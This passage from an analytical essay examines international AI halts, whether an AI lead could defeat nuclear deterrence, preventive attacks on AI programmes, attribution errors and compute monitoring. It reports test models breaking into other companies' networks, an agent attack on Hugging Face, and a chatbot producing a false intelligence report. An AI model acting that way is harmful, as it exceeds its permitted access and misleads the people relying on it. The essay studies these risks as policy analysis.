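But delay would make the final agreement harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues designed their draft for the AI of 2025, which did not seem able to help much in building its successors, so stopping new training was enough. By September 2026, Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation. If existing models can do important AI research, inspectors must also check what those models are being used for, which is harder and more intrusive.

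A country could also expel the inspectors and quickly build superintelligence with the chips it already had. If governments instead destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more. This delay would make war less likely, because other countries could try sanctions for years before considering an attack. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and because they thought governments would be more likely to accept this.

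Some safety researchers prefer slow, supervised development to a halt, and complain that MIRI's plan has no way to end the halt. They expect more capable AI to help with alignment research, which a ban on much of AI research would slow. Agreements of this kind often broke down in war games that one of these researchers helped run. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could trust early human-level AI with alignment research. They also suggest conditions for ending the halt, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

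These conditions appear in the commentary, not in the articles of the agreement, so the council would not have to lift the ban once researchers had met them. If China thought superintelligence was now safe to build and the United States disagreed, China could accept the ban indefinitely, cheat, or withdraw and give up its chips. Agreeing in advance on a clear test for ending the halt would make cheating less tempting.

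### What a verified halt would need

Members that kept to the agreement would need to detect cheating early enough to respond, but they would not need a lead in capability over one another. The United States and China together could easily overpower a country without nuclear weapons, and could often stop it just by refusing to sell it chips.

If a nuclear-armed country refused to stop, the coalition would have to rely on economic pressure and, if that failed, on its willingness to risk nuclear war. By halting AI development, the coalition would have given up its most likely way of gaining a strategic monopoly. But if the United States and China both complied, no other nuclear-armed country would be close to the front of AI development, so there would be more time for economic pressure to work.

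The halt's legitimacy would come from the consent of the countries it restrained. Consent would be weaker outside the United States and China, because those two governments would decide who could own large numbers of AI chips, and non-members would have no right to any. Tracking researchers would also trouble people who fear state surveillance. Scher and colleagues answer that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, which would be a far greater threat to freedom.

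Russia, with its large arsenal and weak AI programme, would be especially hard to bring in, and the later draft does not guarantee it a seat on the council. A seat might persuade Russia to join without any threat of force, but the consensus rule would then let it veto any inspection.

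## Could advanced AI remove a rival's ability to retaliate?

Russia's refusal to join a halt would matter much less if advanced AI could neutralise its nuclear weapons. If AI could do this to every nuclear-armed country, a sufficiently advanced lab or government could in principle stop everyone else's AI projects without fear of retaliation. But if these countries could still retaliate against a rival with even a very large lead in AI, no lead would give anyone a strategic monopoly, and any plan to stop their AI projects without their consent would carry some risk of nuclear war.

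In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could be enough to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. The main sceptics are Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in their 80,000 Hours interview, and Fearon, in the 2025 Perry World House volume. Goldstein and Salib are unsure but suspect that nuclear arsenals would be quite resistant to AI.

### The argument from cost

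Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker would have to do in the same operation. It would have to stop the enemy from launching on warning, find its submarines, find its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks expense, not physics, has kept these out of reach.

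His argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the advantage would shift to the defender.

Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold for the country in the lead. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, as evidence. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration, and most of this is office work that AI might do. But if AI made all of that work free, the companies' costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's. A tenfold saving would also require much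 cheaper production and parts. Pimpale thinks this is possible because design and testing make up most of the price of many parts. For example, a device that satellites use to orient themselves can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

### Finding and destroying the weapons

Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, unlike silos. AI might help find them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites, and recognising patterns that human analysts miss. Pimpale also imagines large fleets of satellites scanning the oceans with radar and lasers, and underwater drones following each submarine they find.

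Winter-Levy explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that submarines are hard to find because the search covers tens of millions of square miles and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter while shipping makes the sea noisier. Nuclear submarines can be so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

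Pimpale acknowledges that satellite radar shows a submarine's wake only in certain conditions, and that satellite lasers need clear weather and reach about 200 metres down. His plan therefore depends on drones, but most current drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position.

A defender could also jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where its forces can protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But defenders do not always react in time. During parts of the 1960s to 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Even then, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal.

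AI is better suited to finding mobile missile launchers. Governments already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train a system on. But defenders can respond cheaply by hiding launchers under nets and in tunnels, building decoys, and moving launchers at night or under cloud.

Pimpale points out in a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime. The launchers would be at known locations in a surprise attack, so he considers an attack "out of the blue" the most feasible kind. This helps an attacker less in a dispute over AI, because a government that saw a rival close to superintelligence, or whose own data centres had just failed, would probably have dispersed its launchers already.

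### Disabling command and control

An attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American command network includes more than 150 systems, among them satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit, and AI would not help much against these. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help the attacker, and the hardest to assess.

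Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. But he cites Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding software flaws, as a sign that AI could help an attacker confuse or delay the defender. A delay would be useful only if the attacker used it to destroy the defender's weapons.

The weapons themselves are harder to reach because, as Goldstein and Salib note, they are not connected to networks and can run on technology that engineers of the 1950s would recognise. To compromise the systems that transmit launch orders, an attacker would probably have to stay hidden in them for a long time. If the defender discovered the intrusion, it could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

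Even a successful attack on the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. Russia has a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy describes as designed to retaliate automatically. Pimpale, however, finds that it transferred launch authority to officers in a bunker, after Soviet planners had rejected full automation as too dangerous.

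Goldstein and Salib describe further steps that a frightened government might take. The United States, where only the president can order a nuclear launch, could give that authority to more people. Other countries could build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop them. A weak state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. All of these steps would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

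### Intercepting the missiles

Missile defence would have to stop any weapons the attacker failed to destroy. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts each one's chance of hitting a warhead at 55 percent. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 percent, if misses were independent, but would use up all 44 on 11 warheads, far fewer than a single submarine can carry.

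AI could improve tracking, help distinguish warheads from decoys and make interceptors cheaper. Pimpale's most ambitious proposal is to put 100,000 interceptors in orbit for about $20 billion. By comparison, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence system. Winter-Levy says a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

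Pimpale's figure assumes that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost $100 instead of about $1,600, and that each interceptor will cost $100,000. American estimates from 1988 imply about $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At the higher launch and interceptor prices, his 100,000 interceptors would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion, which a superpower could still afford over several years.

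The number of interceptors needed is a bigger problem than their cost. Most orbiting interceptors are on the wrong side of the planet at any moment, so Pimpale estimates that a country would need 10,000 of them for each missile that an enemy fired in quick succession from one place. At that rate 100,000 could stop ten missiles, but a Russian submarine can carry 16. He would use cheap ground-based interceptors against the rest, with lasers to help pick out the decoys. He thinks such a system could handle a few dozen missiles but that stopping an intact arsenal is "probably still implausible". So even on his account, missile defence would be useful only after a first strike had destroyed almost all of the enemy's arsenal.

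Attackers also have cheap ways around a missile shield. They can add decoys, fire from unexpected directions or target the defences. They can also disguise their missile tests to mislead an AI trained on the data. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle a bomb into a city and leave it there. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel thousands of miles underwater. Pimpale is not worried about Poseidon, because it can hit only coastal targets and any sensors that can find submarines should also find it.

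### Whether defenders could keep up

The two sides disagree most about who would adapt faster. In the Perry World House volume, Fearon argues that a state has many ways to keep its rivals' cities vulnerable, even without AGI of its own. He therefore sees no reason to expect a sudden leap in military power from reaching AGI first, or to take dangerous steps now to prevent one. Winter-Levy and Lalwani likewise stress that many countermeasures are simple.

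Pimpale agrees that countermeasures would work at first, but he expects the leading country's AI to overcome them faster than a rival could invent new ones. He estimates that a country could escape nuclear deterrence two to five years after gaining a large enough lead.

That would be very fast for military construction. Kristensen and Korda report that America's next land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original budget, and that Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. AI might remove much of the design work and paperwork behind such delays. But Pimpale concedes that experiments take time, that factories depend on practical knowledge AI may not be able to supply, and that a large missile shield would be very hard to hide. Its builder would have to finish several huge projects while its rivals watched, and a rival would need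 to preserve only one reliable way to retaliate.

Winter-Levy describes a quicker and less visible route, in which a government might use AI to extract far more from the intelligence it already collects. That would require no new satellites or interceptors. This route seems more dangerous than Pimpale's construction programme, because a rival might not notice the advance and so couldn't respond to it.

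Very fast progress would also weaken the sceptics' case. Pimpale bases his dates on the AI of early 2026, and since then Amodei has warned that AI is speeding up the development of its successors. Lalwani says an intelligence explosion could change the outlook for deterrence. She and Winter-Levy still expect the laws of physics and the slowness of armed forces to impose some limits, but they accept that AI might invent methods nobody can anticipate.

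Deudney and Singh go further and argue that humans cannot judge what a superintelligence could do. If they are right, neither the sceptics' reassurances nor Pimpale's estimates are worth much. A leader whose AI predicted a perfect disarming strike would also have no way to check the prediction. He would have to risk his country by trusting a superintelligence, even though the usual reason for stopping other people's projects is that nobody knows how to make such systems trustworthy.

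### How many warheads would survive

Suppose a country has 600 nuclear warheads, slightly fewer than China's estimated 620, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. Suppose also that the fate of one warhead has no effect on the others. On average, six would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 600th power, or about 0.24 percent. For a 90 percent chance that none survives, the attacker would need about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one.

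The table repeats the calculation with SIPRI's figures for January 2026. It includes the 1,000 warheads that SIPRI thinks China might exceed by 2030.

| Arsenal | Average number surviving at 99% | Chance that none survives at 99% | Rate needed for a 90% chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 225 | 2.3 | 10% | 99.953% |
| China, 620 | 6.2 | 0.2% | 99.983% |
| China by 2030, 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 99.989% |
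| Russia, 4,400 | 44 | Practically zero | 99.998% |

An actor trying to stop AI projects everywhere might have to disarm several countries at once. If it destroyed 99 percent of Chinese and Russian warheads, about 50 would survive.

The attacker could combine several methods, so its position is less hopeless than it looks from these figures. If a first strike, a cyberattack and a missile shield each stopped a little over 94 percent of the remaining warheads, together they would stop 99.98 percent. No single method would have to be nearly perfect, which is the best argument for taking Pimpale's scenario seriously.

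The attacker's leaders might also tolerate some losses. With 600 warheads and a 99 percent success rate, the chance that no more than two survive is only about 6 percent, but fewer than 20 would almost certainly survive. A government that believed in damage limitation might accept those odds.

The calculation is least realistic in treating each warhead's survival as independent, because warheads share submarines, launchers, storage sites and chains of command. Kristensen and Korda estimate that only about 34 of China's warheads were deployed in January 2026, with the rest in storage. Britain normally has one missile submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. If an attacker could destroy everything in port, a 99 percent chance of finding that submarine would give it a 99 percent chance of complete success, compared with the 10 percent shown in the table.

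Shared weaknesses can change the result. If all 600 warheads depend on one communications system, and an attacker has an even chance of disabling it completely, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation rises from 0.24 percent to about 50 percent. Defenders therefore want several kinds of weapon and more than one way to give the order to retaliate.

The attacker's methods can also fail together. A decoy that fools the attacker's sensors might defeat both the first strike and the missile shield, and one leaked document could warn the enemy of the whole plan. If the chance of such a failure is 5 percent, the overall chance of success cannot exceed 95 percent, however reliably the attacker can destroy each warhead.

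### A plan that nobody can rehearse

Engineers normally reach very high reliability by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method stops at least 99.98 percent of warheads, an attacker would need roughly 15,000 realistic trials without a failure. The attacker could test an interceptor or a sensor many times, but not the whole operation against every enemy submarine, launcher and command post at once.

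Winter-Levy points out that an attacker can't test its malicious software on the real target, because the enemy might think a first strike had begun. The attacker would have to test it on a model of the enemy's network, and such networks are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Anything the attacker had misunderstood about the network would also be wrong in the model.

AI could also improve deception. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that a defender could use AI to design decoys and false signals. She asks whether a president would believe an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as completely certain, and whether he would then act on it. Acting on it might mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons.

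Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles could make the decision to attack easier. They would allow much smaller warheads, which he says might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one moral objection, but the attacker would still not know whether the attack would work.

A government might hope to avoid attacking by displaying its new weapons and demanding surrender. Pimpale notes that this could save many lives but would also show the rival which countermeasures to build. And the rival might not believe in an untested capability.

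### The effects of fear

Nuclear-armed governments may react long before anyone can disarm them. Pimpale expects that if they believe AI could defeat their deterrents, they will build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. Launch on warning protects missiles in silos, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

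China already appears to be moving in this direction, though for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China still says it would never use nuclear weapons first.

Two false alarms show the danger. Pimpale recounts that in 1980 a caller woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, to report hundreds of missiles heading for the United States. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning President Carter when he learned in a second call that the report was a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for a missile launch.

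Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, but maintaining it could become more dangerous. States could make their arsenals harder to destroy by giving launch authority to junior officers, reducing radio contact with submarines and driving mobile launchers faster, but these measures would also make accidents more likely. A lab or government could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war just by seeming to approach the ability to disarm its rivals.

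### Disabling chips instead

Stopping a country's AI projects may take much less power than disarming it. As MAIM's proponents argue, data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, so cyberattacks or covert sabotage could disrupt them without superintelligence.

Partial success is also far more useful against AI chips than against nuclear weapons. Destroying 90 percent of a country's chips could set its AI projects back by years, and the attacker could try again later to destroy the rest. But a nuclear power that kept a tenth of its warheads could still retaliate, and even one surviving submarine might destroy the attacker's cities within the hour.

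An AI system might therefore be able to wreck every rival data centre long before it could disarm a nuclear power. Delaney expects that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm such a country and might leave it with dozens of warheads ready to launch. An attack on chips alone would leave all the victim's warheads intact, and the attacker would be relying on the victim's reluctance to use them.

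## Would a nuclear-armed state fight over an AI programme?

Nuclear-armed states have recently suffered serious attacks without using their nuclear weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers. Russian doctrine lists attacks on sites its nuclear forces depend on as a possible reason for nuclear use, yet Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. Iran has fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel since 2024. Israel, which has nuclear weapons but does not admit it, has also used only conventional weapons in response.

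On this evidence, a country that lost its data centres to a cyberattack or an air raid would probably not go straight to nuclear weapons. But Russia and Israel had other ways to hit back, and neither seems to have believed that the attack would leave it permanently at the attacker's mercy. A country might believe this if it lost its AI programme to a rival on the verge of superintelligence.

### How a state might respond

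In his chapter of the 2025 Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller of RAND says that a state's response to an attack on its AI programme would depend heavily on how destructive and outrageous the attack was, and on how clearly the state could identify the attacker. An attacker could fire missiles at data centres, corrupt a model, cut off the electricity, or bribe or kill researchers.

Mueller thinks a government that wants to deter attacks on its AI industry would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry. An attacker that is behind in AI would lose little by trading data centre for data centre. The victim would therefore look for other targets, such as power grids, ports or military bases, and the attacker would then have its own losses to avenge. A fight over AI could turn into a general war that nobody planned.

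A state might first use its nuclear weapons as a threat. Fearon writes in the same volume that a nuclear-armed country under pressure on a vital matter can raise the risk of nuclear war, or do limited nuclear damage, without launching everything it has. If the auction he describes were over AI, each side might sincerely think it cared more than the other, because the state under attack would be fighting for its independence and an attacker that feared misaligned AI would believe it was fighting for human survival. If each expected the other to drop out, the bidding could go very high.

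A threat of retaliation might also prevent a second attack on any remaining chips, so the victim would have a reason to make the threat quickly.

### The RAND analysis of preventive attack

A state might also strike first to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. Burdette and Demelash studied this in a RAND working paper, since published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They ask what political leaders would do if AGI seemed likely to change the balance of power, and do not try to predict the technology itself.

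In their account, a preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift in power that will leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and also believes that force could prevent the shift at an acceptable cost. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter about AI research, quotes the four variables they use:

1. What kind of shift in power leaders expect.
2. How well the available kinds of attack would work.
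3. What those attacks would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a future in which the rival makes extreme demands once it is stronger.

The danger of war is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to arrive quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that has fallen behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk war.

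There is a trade-off between effectiveness and cost, because low-cost sabotage may only delay a project. Mueller argues that if an attack costs almost nothing, a government may try it even with a tiny chance of success, so good defences do not deter it. Covert sabotage is therefore much more likely than open war.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Most writing on AI races, including Katzke and Futerman's Manhattan Trap, treats an attack by the country that is behind as the greater danger. But that country would have to risk war on the basis of a forecast. A government that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect it to make an attack more effective and retaliation less likely.

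This finding counts against the plan in which one state wins the AI race and then enforces restraint. The most dangerous period might come after it wins, when it tries to stop everyone else's projects while some of its rivals still have nuclear weapons.

Mueller gives two reasons why China might leave an American project alone. Its leaders could let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results, and expect to make better use of them. They would then want spies in American labs and would gain nothing by sabotaging the labs. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI that a private company had built. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could lead leaders to fear the worst, or it could make them hesitate to take a great risk against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

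Because so much depends on what leaders believe, Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises them. Telling governments how powerful AI may become gives them a chance to prepare, but also a motive to attack. People who campaign for an international halt face the same dilemma, and the effect of their warnings depends largely on which fear they spread. A government that fears only its rival's victory has a reason to race as well as to attack. One that believes nobody can control superintelligence has as much reason to stop its own project as its rival's, so it has something to offer in a negotiation.

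### What past cases suggest

History offers several cases in which a government attacked a rival's weapons programme, or thought seriously about it.

| Target | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Not until August 1949 | Bertrand Russell and others urged threats of war, but the United States did not attack |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Yes | The United States blockaded Cuba and made a deal |
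| China, 1963–64 | Not until October 1964 | American officials considered an attack and decided against it |
| China, 1969 | Yes, a small number | Soviet officials hinted at an attack but did not carry it out |
| Iran, Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | No | Sabotage damaged centrifuges |
| Iran, 2025 | No | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |
| Iran, 2026 | No | The United States and Israel attacked again |

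Every attack in the table that went ahead was on a country without nuclear weapons. There are too few cases to establish a rule, and no country has yet faced a rival close to building superintelligence. Still, Burdette and Demelash's framework would predict this pattern, because a nuclear arsenal makes an attack much more dangerous for the attacker.

Russell mostly wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war, rather than attack it by surprise, to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. Historians still argue about how far he would have gone. He gave up the idea after the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and by the late 1950s he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament.

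The American debate about China's nuclear programme is better evidence, because the people involved had the power to act. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, and Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the following year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. President Johnson's advisers decided to let China carry out its first test. China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, but they held back, largely because they expected the shift in power to be small. Leaders who expected AGI to overturn the balance of power would not have that reason for restraint.

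Five years later, after fighting broke out on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. China had only a small nuclear arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union was vastly stronger, but it did not attack. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so the hint of an attack may have achieved more than an attack would have.

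The Cuban missile crisis is the best evidence that a government will risk nuclear war to stop an unfavourable shift in power. Kennedy considered bombing the missile sites, but his air force could not promise to destroy every missile. He chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw missiles from Turkey. The Americans did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, so an invasion would have been far more dangerous than they realised.

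Iran's responses to attack varied. After Stuxnet it replaced its damaged centrifuges, and American officials later blamed it for cyberattacks on US banks that may have been revenge. In June 2025 it responded to bombing by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, but gave warning first. In 2026 it struck countries across the Gulf. Restraint after one attack therefore does not reliably predict restraint after the next. The 2025 bombing also failed to settle the dispute, and the attackers struck again within a year.

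Data centres were also attacked in the 2026 war. In March Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks show how vulnerable data centres are. But because neither host country has nuclear weapons and the United States was already bombing Iran, they are weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to a peacetime strike on a data centre on its own soil.

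### Why the fear of catastrophe may not stop a race

In most of these cases, a government decided not to attack because of the likely consequences. David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests that such consequences may not deter attacks in the race to build AGI.

In the model's nuclear case, the size of the prize needed to justify a first strike depends on how likely the strike is to disarm the enemy and how much damage retaliation would do. If an attacker loses 1 unit by striking and would lose another 100 to retaliation, then with an even chance of success it needs a prize worth more than 102, which exceeds the damage from retaliation. When success is uncertain, the threat of more destructive retaliation makes attacking less attractive, because a country can avoid that damage by not attacking.

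Tan argues that a country in a race to AGI cannot avoid the damage by waiting, because a misaligned AGI would harm everyone. As a simplified example, suppose two countries can each deploy an AGI, and any AGI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. If the AGI works, the country that deployed it first gains 10 and the other gets nothing. Deploying an AGI lowers a country's payoff by 1.

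- A country that goes first can expect half of 10, minus half of 100, minus 1, which is −46.
- A country that waits while its rival goes first can expect half of zero minus half of 100, which is −50.

Going first is better by 4, although the country expects a terrible result. If the catastrophe were a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the two figures would be −496 and −500, and going first would still be better by 4. The size of the catastrophe cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational countries deploy AGI even though they expect a loss. He finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

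This result assumes, among other things, that the rival will go ahead regardless. If both countries held back in the example, each would get zero, far better than −46. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the choice countries face before a race starts. They find that both sides can keep to safe development if the expected harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan's model describes a race already under way, so it doesn't show that countries must start one.

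The cancellation also requires a catastrophe to be equally likely whoever builds the AGI. If the rival's AGI had a 40 percent chance of causing one, waiting would give −40 and going first −46, so the country should wait. In practice each government would probably think its own engineers were more careful, which would give both a further reason to hurry.

Finally, Tan assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. In the example, waiting becomes the better choice if the loser of a successful race keeps a position worth more than 8, against the winner's 10. A nuclear arsenal that still deterred the winner might be worth that much, and the fear of catastrophe could then once again keep countries from racing.

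Tan suggests making the winner share the prize, or making whoever deploys an unsafe AGI pay for the harm. Nobody could collect damages from a superpower, but sharing might work between states. If the winner in the example had to give the loser 4 of its 10, neither would gain anything by going first, as long as both believed the winner would keep this promise. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an early test of this prediction. It helped persuade Anthropic's chief executive to call for slower progress, which is much easier than achieving it.

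In the model, countries can only deploy or wait. A country too far behind to deploy first might use force instead, and its calculation would look more like the nuclear one. Suppose that attacking the leader's data centres would cause the attacker 1 unit of harm and have an even chance of stopping the project, and that nuclear retaliation would cause it 100 units. If the attacker sees a 5 percent chance of retaliation, the attack is worthwhile if the leader's success would cause it more than 12 units of harm. At a 30 percent chance, the threshold is 62. The victim would still have all its nuclear weapons, so the chance of retaliation depends on what its government decides.

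### Mistakes about who did what

Those leaders first have to work out whether anyone attacked them. Press accounts of Stuxnet describe Iranian engineers blaming faulty parts and one another before anyone discovered the worm. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so false accusations could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose saboteurs caused 5 out of 100 serious failures, and investigators recognised sabotage nine times out of ten but also wrongly found it in one accident out of ten. On average, they would make 4.5 correct accusations and 9.5 false ones.

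Even if the sabotage was real, the victim might blame the wrong country. Russia has its own reasons to sabotage American AI projects, and if it did, Washington might suspect China. An AI system might also attack without anyone having ordered it to. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) recounts how models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026 unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. If an American model broke into a Chinese lab in the same way, Beijing would have to judge whether the US government had ordered the attack.

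Fearon argues that a government unable to tell whether a failure is a fault or an enemy's work will have less confidence in its own military systems, and may be slower to start a complicated operation. He thinks this could slightly favour peace if both sides are about equally uncertain. But Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a first strike, even unfounded ones, could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

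An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how AI can itself create a false alarm between nuclear powers. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account of CNN's four sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and it drew a false conclusion about the cargo from public information and classified intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other.

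Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials re-examined the intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Biddle and Schuler both rely on CNN's reporting, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

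One of CNN's sources said the mistake "almost started a war", and Biddle writes that it could have led to human extinction. The reported facts don't support a claim that strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. China was furious but responded with protests. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that inspection, especially if someone had been killed, but it would still have taken several more decisions to reach a nuclear exchange.

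Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. If so, a false report is most dangerous when leaders are already considering force and take it as proof that they must act now. A report that a rival was days away from superintelligence could have that effect. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders in such a crisis might be working through huge amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure, while third parties spread convincing fakes. American officials caught the error about the ship by going back to the intelligence behind the report. A claim that a foreign lab had automated its research would be much harder to check.

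## Can governments watch each other's AI projects and keep to limits?

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its paper filters. The dust came from the first Soviet nuclear test, five days earlier. The plane had detected a bomb that intelligence analysts thought was probably still years away. On 20 September, while scientists were still studying the samples, the CIA circulated an estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953.

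Governments would need similar evidence about AI. Under MAIM they must know when a rival is close enough to superintelligence to justify sabotage, and under an agreement they must know whether anyone is cheating. But training an AI model releases nothing that drifts across borders. The filters also detected the Soviet bomb only after a successful test. The United States could tolerate the delay because the Soviet Union still needed years to build a large arsenal. A government that learned of a rival's superintelligence five days late might be unable to do anything about it.

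### What outsiders can see

Very large data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to observe. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates their size from satellite images and building permits, partly by counting the cooling units. Intelligence agencies can also use infrared images, electricity records and intercepted messages.

Satellite images could help enforce a cap on the very largest AI projects, but not the far lower limit in MIRI's draft agreement, which would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. By the arithmetic behind the agreement's 16-chip rule, about 400 H100 chips could reach that limit in a month. With cooling, they would draw roughly half a megawatt, about as much as a large office building. A run a thousand times bigger, spread over three months, would take some 130,000 chips and 180 megawatts, which is much harder to hide.

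Developers can also split a training run among several sites. Normally the chips exchange results constantly over very fast links. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method, DiLoCo, in which separate groups of chips run hundreds of steps between exchanges of results. With eight groups, the method needed 500 times less communication than ordinary training and produced an equally good model. The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines on three continents. The training run took about 6 × 10²² operations, enough to need inspectors' approval under MIRI's draft. Splitting a run makes the hardware harder to find, but the developer still has to obtain the chips.

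Chip sales records might reveal projects that satellites miss. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so anyone with access to their records could work out roughly how many of these chips each country has. This will get harder as China develops its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they tried to build up their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Such restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage China to build a supply chain that foreigners cannot monitor.

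MAIM depends most on knowing how good a lab's unreleased models are and how much of its research they do, but these are the hardest things to observe. An algorithm that halves the cost of training fits on a memory stick. Outsiders may hear of it from a former employee or a spy, or may only infer it from a new product after the lab has used it for months. A data centre could serve customers by day and train a new model at night, and it would look much the same in a satellite image.

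### How inspectors could check the chips

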